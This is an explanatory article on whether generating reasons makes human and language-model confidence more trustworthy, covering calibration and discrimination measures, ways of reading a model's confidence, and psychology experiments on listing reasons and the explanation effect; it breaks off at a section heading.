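# Does generating reasons make a model's confidence more or less trustworthy?

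## What makes confidence trustworthy, and what counts as giving reasons?

Confidence is an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. A student gives one by saying they are "70% sure" of a date in history, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives) gives one by ending its reply with "confidence: 70%". Psychologists have compared people's estimates with how often they are right since at least the 1970s, and usually find that people are too sure of their answers to hard questions. Machine-learning researchers now do the same for models. Both groups have also studied what happens when the person or model also gives reasons, such as steps of working, a justification or an objection. Reasons might bring confidence closer to the real chance of being right, or they might only make the answer look more certain. Published results are mixed,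 and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what studies mean by "confidence", "better" and "reasons".

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches the success rate: of all answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. Write $C$ for the confidence in an answer, and let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every value } c.$$

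Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. If a model gives a single answer with 70% confidence, neither a right nor a wrong result shows that 70% was a bad estimate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

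Trustworthiness also depends on *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists also call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) applies it to both people and models. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) notes that calibration can be perfect while discrimination is very low, and vice versa. Poor calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, according to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), while a score with no discrimination at all gives them no information about whether an answer is right.

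*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. A negative value means underconfidence.

### Three scores

Most studies of models report *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size $n_m$:

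$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

A lower calibration error is better. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which later papers commonly cite for this measure, found that newer networks were less well calibrated even though they made fewer errors. A gain in accuracy from reasoning therefore doesn't alone show that confidence has improved too. Developers seldom publish calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

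ECE depends on how the researcher bins the confidence values. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten for the same set of values.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

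Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to write down a probability they did not believe. The algebra is short. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the forecaster states $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. Exaggeration costs something on average, and so does false modesty. Brier's own formula added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value of the version above. Both versions are still around, which makes Brier scores from different papers risky to compare.

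*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists as the chance that a random diseased patient's scan gets a more suspicious rating than a random healthy patient's. For confidence, take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer, with $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones:

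$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} S(c_i, c_j),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) likens this to a bet that the right answer of the pair carries the higher confidence: AUROC is how often the bet wins. Chance level is 0.5. Only the order of the values counts, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC where it was.

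### Ten answers, scored three ways

If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, its average confidence exceeds its success rate by 0.30. All ten answers fall in one bin, so ECE is also 0.30. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. AUROC is 0.5 because the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

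If the same ten answers are each given 60% confidence instead, overconfidence and ECE drop to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5 because right and wrong answers still have the same confidence.

In the final example, the model gives 90% confidence to the six right answers and 30% to the four wrong ones. Confidence is 0.10 too low on the right answers and 0.30 too high on the wrong ones, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18. The Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.042, and in all 24 pairs the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one.

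| Confidence given | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the right ones, 30% on the wrong ones | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.042 | 1 |

Anyone who had to act on these answers would prefer the split between 90% and 30% to a flat 60%, because a cut-off at 50% catches every mistake. Moving from the flat 60% to the split worsens calibration as measured by ECE, but it improves the Brier score and makes discrimination perfect.

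The Brier score sides with AUROC here because it contains a discrimination term. The meteorologist A. H. Murphy showed in 1973 that it breaks into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{n_m}{N}(\text{acc}_m - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{acc}\,(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

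Here acc without a subscript is accuracy over all the answers. For the ten answers, the sum is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 with 90% confidence in every answer, 0 − 0 + 0.24 with 60% confidence in every answer, and 0.042 − 0.24 + 0.24 with the split.

The uncertainty term makes Brier scores harder to compare when reasoning also makes answers more accurate. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, and confidence is a flat 60% before and a flat 80% after, the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.16 even though neither calibration nor discrimination has improved. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* warns that measures of discrimination also depend on ability at the task. Looking only at questions where the answer is the same with and without reasoning is a partial remedy.

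Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, ran that check among others. They asked seven models the same exam-style questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning first. Over all the questions, reasoning slightly worsened the ECE of Google's Gemma-2-9B, from 0.23 to 0.24, but slightly improved its Brier score, from 0.53 to 0.50. (Values that high are probably on Brier's original scale.) The Brier score and AUROC can also rank two models differently. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary counterparts. On one set of hard mathematics questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a better Brier score than its counterpart (0.216 against 0.256) but a worse AUROC (0.633 against 0.681).

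Training can produce something close to the flat 60%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its reports among a few values it used often, and its confidence still did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

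### How a model writes, and how to read its confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. One token joins the text, usually by a weighted random draw, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the steps:

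$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The text a model has already written, including its own reasoning, therefore affects what it writes next. A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a question before it answers. Fu and colleagues obtained one by telling each model to "think step by step before answering, considering at least three steps". Their other prompt allowed only the letter of the chosen option. A *reasoning trace* is the chain of thought from one run. A *reasoning model* is one whose training makes it produce long chains of thought by default, in which it checks its work, tries alternative approaches and backtracks. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. A *reasoning budget* is the amount of text that a model may or must produce before answering.

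Researchers read a model's confidence in three main ways.

*Answer-token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer as it writes them. On a multiple-choice question it might be 0.55 for the letter B, with the other letters sharing most of the rest. Researchers don't have to ask the model anything extra, but they need access to the probabilities, which ordinary users do not see. For longer answers, they must also decide which tokens count as the answer and how to correct for length.

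*Stated confidence* is what the model reports in words or numbers, called "verbalized confidence" in papers on models. It comes closest to what psychologists collect from people. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, asked for one of ten bands running from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The wording of the request can matter a great deal. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five verbal labels. The two sets of reports had a rank correlation of only 0.13. Of 15,000 numerical reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in about a quarter of those cases the model still declined to answer when a wrong answer would have lost it points.

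*Agreement confidence* is the share of repeated, independent runs that end in the same answer. If seven out of ten runs answer B, the agreement confidence in B is 70%. Repeated runs multiply the compute required, and ten runs can only give confidence in steps of 10 percentage points. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares agreement with stated confidence by AUROC alone, on the ground that neither scale is reliable enough to take at face value.

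Koriat has proposed that human confidence works rather like agreement. On this account, a person choosing between two answers calls up a sample of considerations, and their confidence depends on how consistently those considerations favour one answer. Such confidence measures whether the person would give the same answer again, not whether it is right. Similarly, a model that makes the same mistake in every run gets an agreement confidence of 100%.

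The difference between these measures grows once a model reasons first. Write $r$ for a reasoning trace and $a$ for an answer. The overall chance that the model ends on $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Agreement over many runs estimates the whole sum, while answer-token probability after a single trace gives only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for that trace. If half the traces lead to A and half to B, and each trace nearly determines the answer, the token probability can be 0.99 in every run while agreement is 50%. *Answer conditioning* is the rise in answer-token probability because the trace already implies the answer.

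The choice of measure can determine which kind of confidence looks better, even on the same questions. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated and agreement confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence, converted from the verbal labels and recalibrated, had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070). Agreement had twice the discrimination term and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it stayed near the average success rate, like the flat 60% in the ten-answer example. Agreement is more useful for deciding which answers to check.

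Confidence given before any reasoning estimates $P(\text{right} \mid x)$, the chance that the model will solve the question. Confidence given afterwards estimates $P(\text{right} \mid x, r, a)$, the chance that this particular answer, reached by this reasoning, is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) argues that the two need different training targets. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven runs out of ten. Before reasoning, it should ideally report 70% confidence every time. Afterwards, it should report more in the successful runs and less in the failed ones, to the extent that the reasoning trace shows whether the answer is right. A rise in confidence after reasoning is therefore not necessarily an error, but it is one if it happens just as often in the failed runs.

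### Kinds of reasons

Reasons can come before or after the choice of an answer, and they can speak for it or against it.

A person can reason before answering by working out a sum on paper, and a model can do so in a chain of thought. For people, the open question is whether working through a problem exposes gaps in their knowledge or mostly makes them feel they have done the work. For models, the question is whether the chain of thought contains information about the answer's correctness, or whether confidence rises simply because the text now points to one answer.

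A justification gives reasons for an answer already chosen. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had volunteers pick one of two answers to general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Some volunteers then wrote down the best reason for their choice. Someone who picked Rome might recall a Roman legend about the Sabine women, or note that nothing about India brings the name to mind. Both are *supporting reasons*, since a point against the rejected answer also favours the chosen one. If people already have such points in mind when they judge their confidence, writing one down should change little. A model's justification comes after its answer, so it cannot have helped produce that answer. It can still affect a later confidence report, and may do so whether or not the answer is right.

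A *contradicting reason* speaks against the chosen answer or for the rejected one. Asking for such reasons is an obvious remedy for overconfidence. As the ten-answer example shows, objections that lower confidence by the same amount on every answer can repair calibration but leave discrimination unchanged. To improve discrimination, they must lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones. For people, that depends on finding the objections that matter. Models may be fluent enough to write equally plausible objections to right and wrong answers.

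Explaining rival answers goes further, because each candidate gets its own case. In another experiment, Koriat and colleagues had people list reasons for and against both answers in a two-by-two table before choosing. But explaining how something could be true makes people judge it more likely, which is called the *explanation effect*. Explaining a single answer could therefore inflate confidence in it, while explaining its rivals as well might spread belief more evenly. For models, the question is whether writing a case for each option moves confidence towards the better-supported option or towards the one argued last.

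A long reasoning trace can contain all of these. The model may settle on an answer early and defend it, raise an objection, try another answer, and return to the first. Yoon and colleagues also separated reasoning about the solution from reasoning about how sure to be, and several of their reasoning models rarely reasoned about how sure to be until they were forced to. Comparing confidence with and without reasoning can therefore show that confidence changed, but not which kind of reason changed it.

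## Does listing reasons improve people's calibration?

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested written reasons as a remedy for overconfidence because an earlier remedy had worked suspiciously fast. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had given people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions, and almost all the improvement came after the first round. This suggested that people had simply learned to write down lower numbers, but the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so a habit of writing numbers that were too high could not be the whole problem. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people who lean towards an answer look for evidence in its favour and neglect the rest. If so, making them write down the neglected evidence should help even without feedback.

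### Reasons for and against both answers

In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions by choosing one of two answers and stating a probability between 0.5 and 1 that it was right. They then received ten new questions, each on its own page with a two-by-two table for listing reasons for and against each answer. They tried to fill all four cells with anything from firm facts to gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7, before choosing an answer and stating a probability. Each question took about three minutes. Five people skipped probabilities or misused the scale, which left 68.

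Overconfidence fell from 0.091 to 0.028, and the Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. The calibration-error term of the Brier score fell from 0.022 to 0.005, which Koriat and colleagues ranked among the best results they had ever observed. People gave probabilities of 0.5 more often and 1.0 less often. The remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers with a stated probability of 0.9 or more.

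Nearly two-thirds of the fall in overconfidence came from better answers rather than lower confidence. The share of correct answers rose by 0.040, from 62.9% to 66.9%, while average confidence dropped by 0.023. The rise in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself, and neither was the doubling of the discrimination term from 0.009 to 0.018. The experiment is good evidence that calibration improved, but only weak evidence that people became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

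The experiment also had two weaknesses. Everyone answered the questions that required reasons second, so practice might have improved their calibration. Writing for three minutes might also make people take a question more seriously, whatever they write.

### One reason at a time

The second experiment dealt with both. Two hundred volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way, then 30 more with a writing task between choosing each answer and stating a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. If people neglect contrary evidence, writing a supporting reason should change nothing, because they already have it in mind, while writing a contradicting reason should help. If the effort of writing reasons is what improves calibration, any reason should help, and two should help more than one.

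| Reason written | People | Share correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 0.624 → 0.622 | 0.722 → 0.716 | 0.098 → 0.094 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Contradicting | 55 | 0.638 → 0.653 | 0.713 → 0.704 | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 0.645 → 0.646 | 0.712 → 0.703 | 0.067 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Each pair of numbers gives the result without written reasons and then with them. Supporting reasons changed almost nothing. The only significant change in the table is the fall in calibration error in the group that wrote contradicting reasons. That group's overconfidence also fell, but not significantly. Practice doesn't explain the result, because calibration error showed no trend from one set of ten questions to the next within either half of the session.

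Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons despite the instructions. Dropping people from just one group can bias a comparison, but the improvement was still significant when those 11 were included. People apparently found it harder to produce a contradicting reason alone than a supporting reason, or even one of each.

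The result for "one of each" puzzled the researchers because, if supporting reasons do nothing and contradicting reasons help, writing both should help too. When they read the responses, they noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group were seldom independent of the supporting ones. Many only qualified the supporting reason or cast doubt on it. Perhaps a single supporting reason is enough to bias a person's thinking, unless they have to look for every possible objection, as in the first experiment.

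The results might also have depended on order, since people in the first experiment had listed their reasons before choosing. To test this, Koriat and colleagues had another group of 44 people write one reason for each answer before choosing. Calibration did not improve in this group either, though participants could have silently chosen an answer before writing their reasons.

The apparent difference between the contradicting group and the "one of each" group may be due to chance. Calibration error fell by 0.006 in both groups, but only one of the two falls was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other groups. Before anyone had written a reason, the three groups' calibration errors already ranged from 0.012 to 0.020, a wider spread than the 0.006 fall. The 44 extra people count somewhat against this explanation.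 Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence that one supporting reason does little than that one contradicting reason improves calibration more than one of each.

### Confidence follows the supporting reasons

The tables from the first experiment also show which reasons people used. The 62 volunteers with usable strength ratings gave an average of 3.17 reasons per question. They found more reasons for answers than against them (18.3 and 13.4 over the ten questions) and rated the reasons for as stronger. Koriat and colleagues then added up the strength of each person's reasons on each question and correlated the totals with confidence:

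| Reasons | Role | Correlation with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | Supporting | 0.56 |
| Against the rejected answer | Supporting | 0.37 |
| For the rejected answer | Contradicting | 0.03 |
| Against the chosen answer | Contradicting | 0.00 |

Average confidence was under 0.6 when the first reason for the chosen answer had a strength below 3, and 0.9 when that reason had a strength of 7. The strength of the objections made no difference. Counting the reasons instead of adding up their strength gave a similar but weaker pattern.

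Writing down a contradicting reason helps, even though the second experiment suggests that people ignore such reasons when they judge their confidence. Koriat and colleagues explain this apparent conflict by arguing that the two results concern different comparisons. Having to produce an objection lowers confidence overall, as seen when comparing answers given with and without the task. The correlations compare questions within the task, where people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.

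If this is right, writing an objection works much like the flat cut from 90% to 60% in the ten-answer example. A strong objection would lower confidence no more than a weak one, so people would not really be weighing the evidence. Koriat and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the task may have contributed. They asked for the probability that the chosen answer was correct, and people might have paid more attention to the objections if asked for the probability that it was *wrong*.

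### A hint to be less sure?

Suggestion could also lower confidence across the board, because people who repeatedly have to say why they might be wrong may conclude that the experimenter thinks they are too sure. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' 1983 final report on a US Navy-funded project by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and others, discusses this possibility. People in earlier experiments had hardly reacted to warnings about other people's overconfidence, or to explicit permission to answer 0.5 when guessing, which suggests that a hint would have little effect. But eight specialists who knew the research on overconfidence were underconfident when they answered 500 questions for the project, so people can evidently lower their stated confidence if they take the message seriously.

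Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein looked for a way to prompt contrary thoughts without hinting that people should doubt themselves. As Perceptronics describes the experiment, one group saw each question with one possible answer, and another group saw the same question with two. Adding the second answer reduced overconfidence and improved calibration without any such hint. In a separate condition, people gave reasons for and against their answers, much as in the 1980 study, but their performance did not improve.

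So one of the researchers who reported the 1980 result failed to repeat it. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) wrote in *Categorical Confidence* that few remedies for overconfidence had worked, and that those that had seemed "directive in character". Those remedies may have worked by telling people how to respond instead of giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

Other researchers also had trouble reproducing the benefit. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) cites Fischhoff and MacGregor's 1982 paper on confidence in forecasts and a 1992 conference paper by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka. Given this record, listing reasons can't be counted on to improve people's calibration, even though the first experiment looked good.

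### Were people overconfident to begin with?

Some psychologists doubt that people are biased toward overconfidence. Suppose someone is asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, and picks New York because it is colder. In most pairs of cities the colder one is farther north, but Rome is farther north than New York. Quiz writers like questions of this kind, so a person may know roughly how often the rule works in the world and still look overconfident on a quiz full of exceptions.

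*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) tested this idea by pooling results from studies of two-answer general-knowledge questions. In 35 samples, researchers had defined a natural set of things, such as all the countries of the world, and drawn questions from it at random. In the other 95, they had picked the questions in some other way or not explained how.

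| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by researchers (95 samples) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Drawn at random (35 samples) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Accuracy differed, but confidence was the same. Without written reasons, the 1980 volunteers had an average confidence of 0.72 and got 63% right, which matches the first row almost exactly.

Difficulty explains some of the gap in overconfidence between picked and randomly drawn questions, but not all of it. Randomly drawn questions are easier, and people are less overconfident on easy questions. But when Juslin and colleagues matched samples in which people got about 65% right, overconfidence was still 0.10 for the picked questions and 0.05 for the random ones.

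Juslin and colleagues also argue that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence is a statistical artefact. One cause is random error when people turn a feeling of confidence into a number between 0.5 and 1, since errors near 0.5 can only go up and errors near 1 can only go down. They estimate that this alone would produce overconfidence of 0.06 on a test where people get half the answers right, and underconfidence of 0.06 on a test where they get everything right. Another cause is that overconfidence is calculated as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so if bad luck lowers that share, it raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. When they corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems, the slope relating overconfidence to accuracy shrank from −0.63 to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant.

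People who habitually search only for supporting evidence should be overconfident on easy questions as well as hard ones. Juslin and colleagues found no study in which the questions were drawn at random, more than 75% of answers were correct, and overconfidence was significant. They concluded that the general-knowledge data did not support Koriat and colleagues' explanation, though such a habit might still operate in other tasks.

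Question selection is a strong objection to the explanation, but it cannot explain why people did better with reasons than without, because the 1980 study closely matched its question sets in difficulty and rotated them between conditions. Question selection does affect how useful the remedy would be. People's average confidence is already about right on questions drawn at random, so a habit that lowers it everywhere would tend to make them underconfident.

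### Judging each option on its own

Sieck and colleagues agree that listing reasons is unreliable, but they think part of overconfidence comes from how people search their memories. They propose an *assess-search-construct* model. A person reads the question and assesses, almost at once, which option feels more familiar. They then search memory with that option as the cue, and construct an explanation of why it is true from what they find. Their confidence depends on how good the explanation seems and how easily the facts came to mind. They barely consider the other option, which Sieck and colleagues call option fixation. People tend to believe their explanations are more complete than they are, so they end up too confident.

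The model may also explain why a list of pros and cons can fail. People don't store knowledge as reasons for and against each answer, so the task interferes with their search. Objections to the favoured option are especially hard to find, and people may take that difficulty as reassurance that there are none. Sieck and colleagues therefore tried to make people consider that the other option might be true.

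In the first experiment, 184 students each answered 30 questions on personal finance, 15 with a tempting wrong option and 15 with a weaker one. One question asked which type of car insurance pays for damage to your own car after an accident you caused. The right answer is collision insurance. Some students saw it beside a tempting wrong option, liability insurance, which 35% of high-school seniors had picked in an earlier survey. Others saw it beside comprehensive insurance, which only 10.5% had picked.

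Some students stated their confidence in the usual way. Others rated each option separately from 0 to 100%, as if it were the only one on offer. The researchers then turned the two ratings, $C(A)$ and $C(B)$, into a single confidence:

$$\text{confidence in } A = \frac{C(A)}{C(A) + C(B)}.$$

A student who rated one option 90% and the other 40% would end up with 69% confidence in the first (90/130). Separate ratings reduced average confidence (F(1,180) = 33.7) and overconfidence (F(1,180) = 22.2), where an F of about 4 would have been significant. They had no reliable effect on accuracy.

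Rating the options separately also made confidence respond more to the difficulty of the question. Among students who chose an answer and stated their confidence in the usual way, replacing a tempting wrong option with a weak one raised accuracy by 0.68 standard deviations but confidence by only 0.15. Among those who chose an answer and then rated the options separately, accuracy rose by 0.66 and confidence by 0.67. This result comes closer to showing better discrimination than anything in the 1980 experiments, though Sieck and colleagues did not measure discrimination directly.

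The second experiment, with 141 students, added written explanations. After choosing an answer, students in a new group looked at each option alone, assumed that it was true, and typed a reply to the question "Why is this option true?" They then rated how likely it was to actually be true. Explaining why something is true tends to increase belief in it, so this step could raise students' belief in the options they had neglected. Overconfidence was highest with the usual method, lower with separate ratings and lowest with explanations (F(2,138) = 9.4). Students who wrote explanations were reliably underconfident on some of the questions. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity was weaker than in the first experiment. Replacing a tempting wrong option with a weak one raised confidence by 0.03 standard deviations with the usual method, 0.13 with separate ratings and 0.40 with explanations, but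 the differences between the methods were not significant.

All groups answered questions from the same pool, so a quiz full of exceptions cannot explain why one method produced less overconfidence than another. Random error might explain the difference if some ways of asking are noisier than others. Sieck and colleagues reply that the random-error theories don't predict which ways of asking will be noisier.

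A more practical limitation is that the researchers, not the students, worked out the lower confidence, calculating it afterwards from two ratings that could add up to more than 100%. Sieck and colleagues suggest showing people the combined figure during practice until they can produce it unaided, but they did not test this training.

### Confidence as agreement among considerations

Koriat's self-consistency model, published 32 years after the experiments on reasons, explains overconfidence without assuming a biased search. In this model, a person draws a small, random sample of considerations from a pool that most people with a similar background share. The person picks the answer that more of the considerations favour, and bases their confidence on how much the considerations agree. Koriat assumes a sample of about seven. The volunteers in 1980 listed an average of 3.17 reasons per question,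 but many considerations are hunches or associations that people cannot easily put into words.

Suppose 70% of the pool for some question favours answer A. The chance that a person's sample of seven leans towards A is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{7-k} \approx 0.87.$$

The other 13% of people choose B, but they rarely draw a lopsided sample. The chance of drawing six or seven considerations for A is 0.33, compared with 0.004 for B. Koriat measures the consistency of a sample by $1 - \sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of considerations that favour the chosen answer. It is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous sample. In the example it averages about 0.61 among people who choose A and 0.52 among those who choose B. People who side with the majority should therefore be more confident than those who don't, whether or not A is correct.

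Koriat checked this prediction with 41 people's answers to 105 general-knowledge questions, many of them chosen because they mislead most people. Average confidence was 70.9% for majority answers and 64.6% for minority answers. He also computed a rank correlation between confidence and correctness for each person, on a scale from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most people got wrong, which means that people tended to be more confident in their wrong answers on the second group.

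The same pattern appeared when people guessed the meanings of words in unfamiliar languages and when they compared the lengths of irregular lines. Koriat's *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018) extended it to 16 experiments. On questions that most people got right, confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and on questions that most people got wrong, it was higher for wrong answers. Koriat argues that people seem able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones mainly because most questions, in experiments as in life, are ones that most people get right. In his view, randomly drawn questions may therefore give a fairer picture of calibration, but they hide how badly discrimination can fail.

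If confidence measures the chance of giving the same answer again, it should match repetition better than it matches correctness. The evidence is mixed. On 36 of the general-knowledge questions, people's confidence was 12.4 percentage points higher than their accuracy but only 6.8 points higher than the share of other people who gave the same answer, which fits the model. But when people answered the questions a second time, their original confidence was 12.8 points lower than the share of answers they repeated. Koriat suggests that they may have remembered their first answers. On a line-comparison task, where earlier answers are harder to remember, the shortfall was 7.1 points.

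If the model is right, more effort won't remove one difficulty with using written reasons to improve confidence. On a misleading question, most of what comes to mind favours the wrong answer, so a person could search without bias, report every consideration truthfully and still become surer of a mistake. An instruction to find objections might bring up a point they had missed, but they would then have to give it more weight than all the considerations on the other side. In the 1980 data, people gave objections no visible weight.

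The number of reasons also matters. Koriat describes a later experiment in which people who had to list four reasons supporting their answer were less confident than people who had to list only one, presumably because the extra reasons were hard to find. The 1980 result, in which listing one supporting reason changed nothing, is therefore a poor guide to the effect of listing several.

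## When does explaining make people more sure, and when less?

In the quiz experiments, people gave reasons for answers they had picked themselves, and writing down one supporting reason left their confidence almost unchanged. Explaining has a much bigger effect when the experimenter picks the outcome. In 1977 Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz had people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and then write down why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. Hirt and Markman recount in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) that people who had explained an event thought the patient more likely to do it, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Later experiments found this "explanation effect" with elections, football games and people's own scores on an upcoming test.

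Researchers ask people to rate how likely an event is, how well they understand a mechanism, or where they stand on a policy. Of these ratings, only a probability can be checked against how often events happen, and only if the experimenter knows that rate. In the 1977 experiment, nobody knew how likely the patients in the case histories were to kill themselves, so it shows that explaining raised people's estimates, but it can't show whether the higher estimates were less accurate.

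### Explained beliefs outlast their evidence

Two of the four researchers later tested whether people who had explained a belief would keep it after its evidence was discredited. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford students the records of two firefighters, one successful and one not. For some students, the records suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters, and for others, that they make worse ones. All of these students wrote a one-page explanation of the pattern. The experimenters then told two-thirds of them that the records were made up and that other students had received records suggesting the opposite.

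At the end, all the students estimated how much more often successful firefighters make risky choices than unsuccessful ones do. Among students who still trusted the records, the two groups' average answers were 66 percentage points apart (51.8 and −14.2). Among those who knew that the pattern was invented, the gap was still 37 points (36.0 and −1.3). Students who had never seen the records gave an average of 25.5, which should be a fair guide to where the others' beliefs would return if the records no longer influenced them.

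Every student who saw a pattern in this experiment also explained it, so the persistence could have had other causes. A second experiment compared students who wrote an explanation with students who did not. Anderson and colleagues concluded from both experiments that explaining may account for part of the persistence. A later study by Anderson, which Hirt and Markman cite, found that people remained more confident in theories a week after explaining them.

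### Two accounts of the effect

The older account relies on the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. To explain an outcome, people think of arguments for it. When they later judge how likely it is, they recall those arguments more easily than arguments for other outcomes, and they don't take into account that explaining the outcome made them easier to recall.

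Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this account by asking students to imagine the result of the 1976 US presidential election without explaining it. Those who imagined Gerald Ford winning judged a Ford win more likely than those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning did. The effect therefore doesn't require working out causes.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and emphasised that people explain a hypothesis by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it could account for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, and leads them to read ambiguous evidence in the hypothesis's favour and search for information that bears on it. Rival hypotheses then seem less likely because people aren't considering how well those could account for the evidence.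 On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, so Carroll's result fits this account as well as the older one.

Koehler's account would also explain the 1980 quiz result. Someone who has just chosen "Rome" is already assuming that Rome is correct, so giving a supporting reason requires no new assumption. But a reader with no view about a patient's future assumes a particular outcome only because of the task.

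### Considering the opposite

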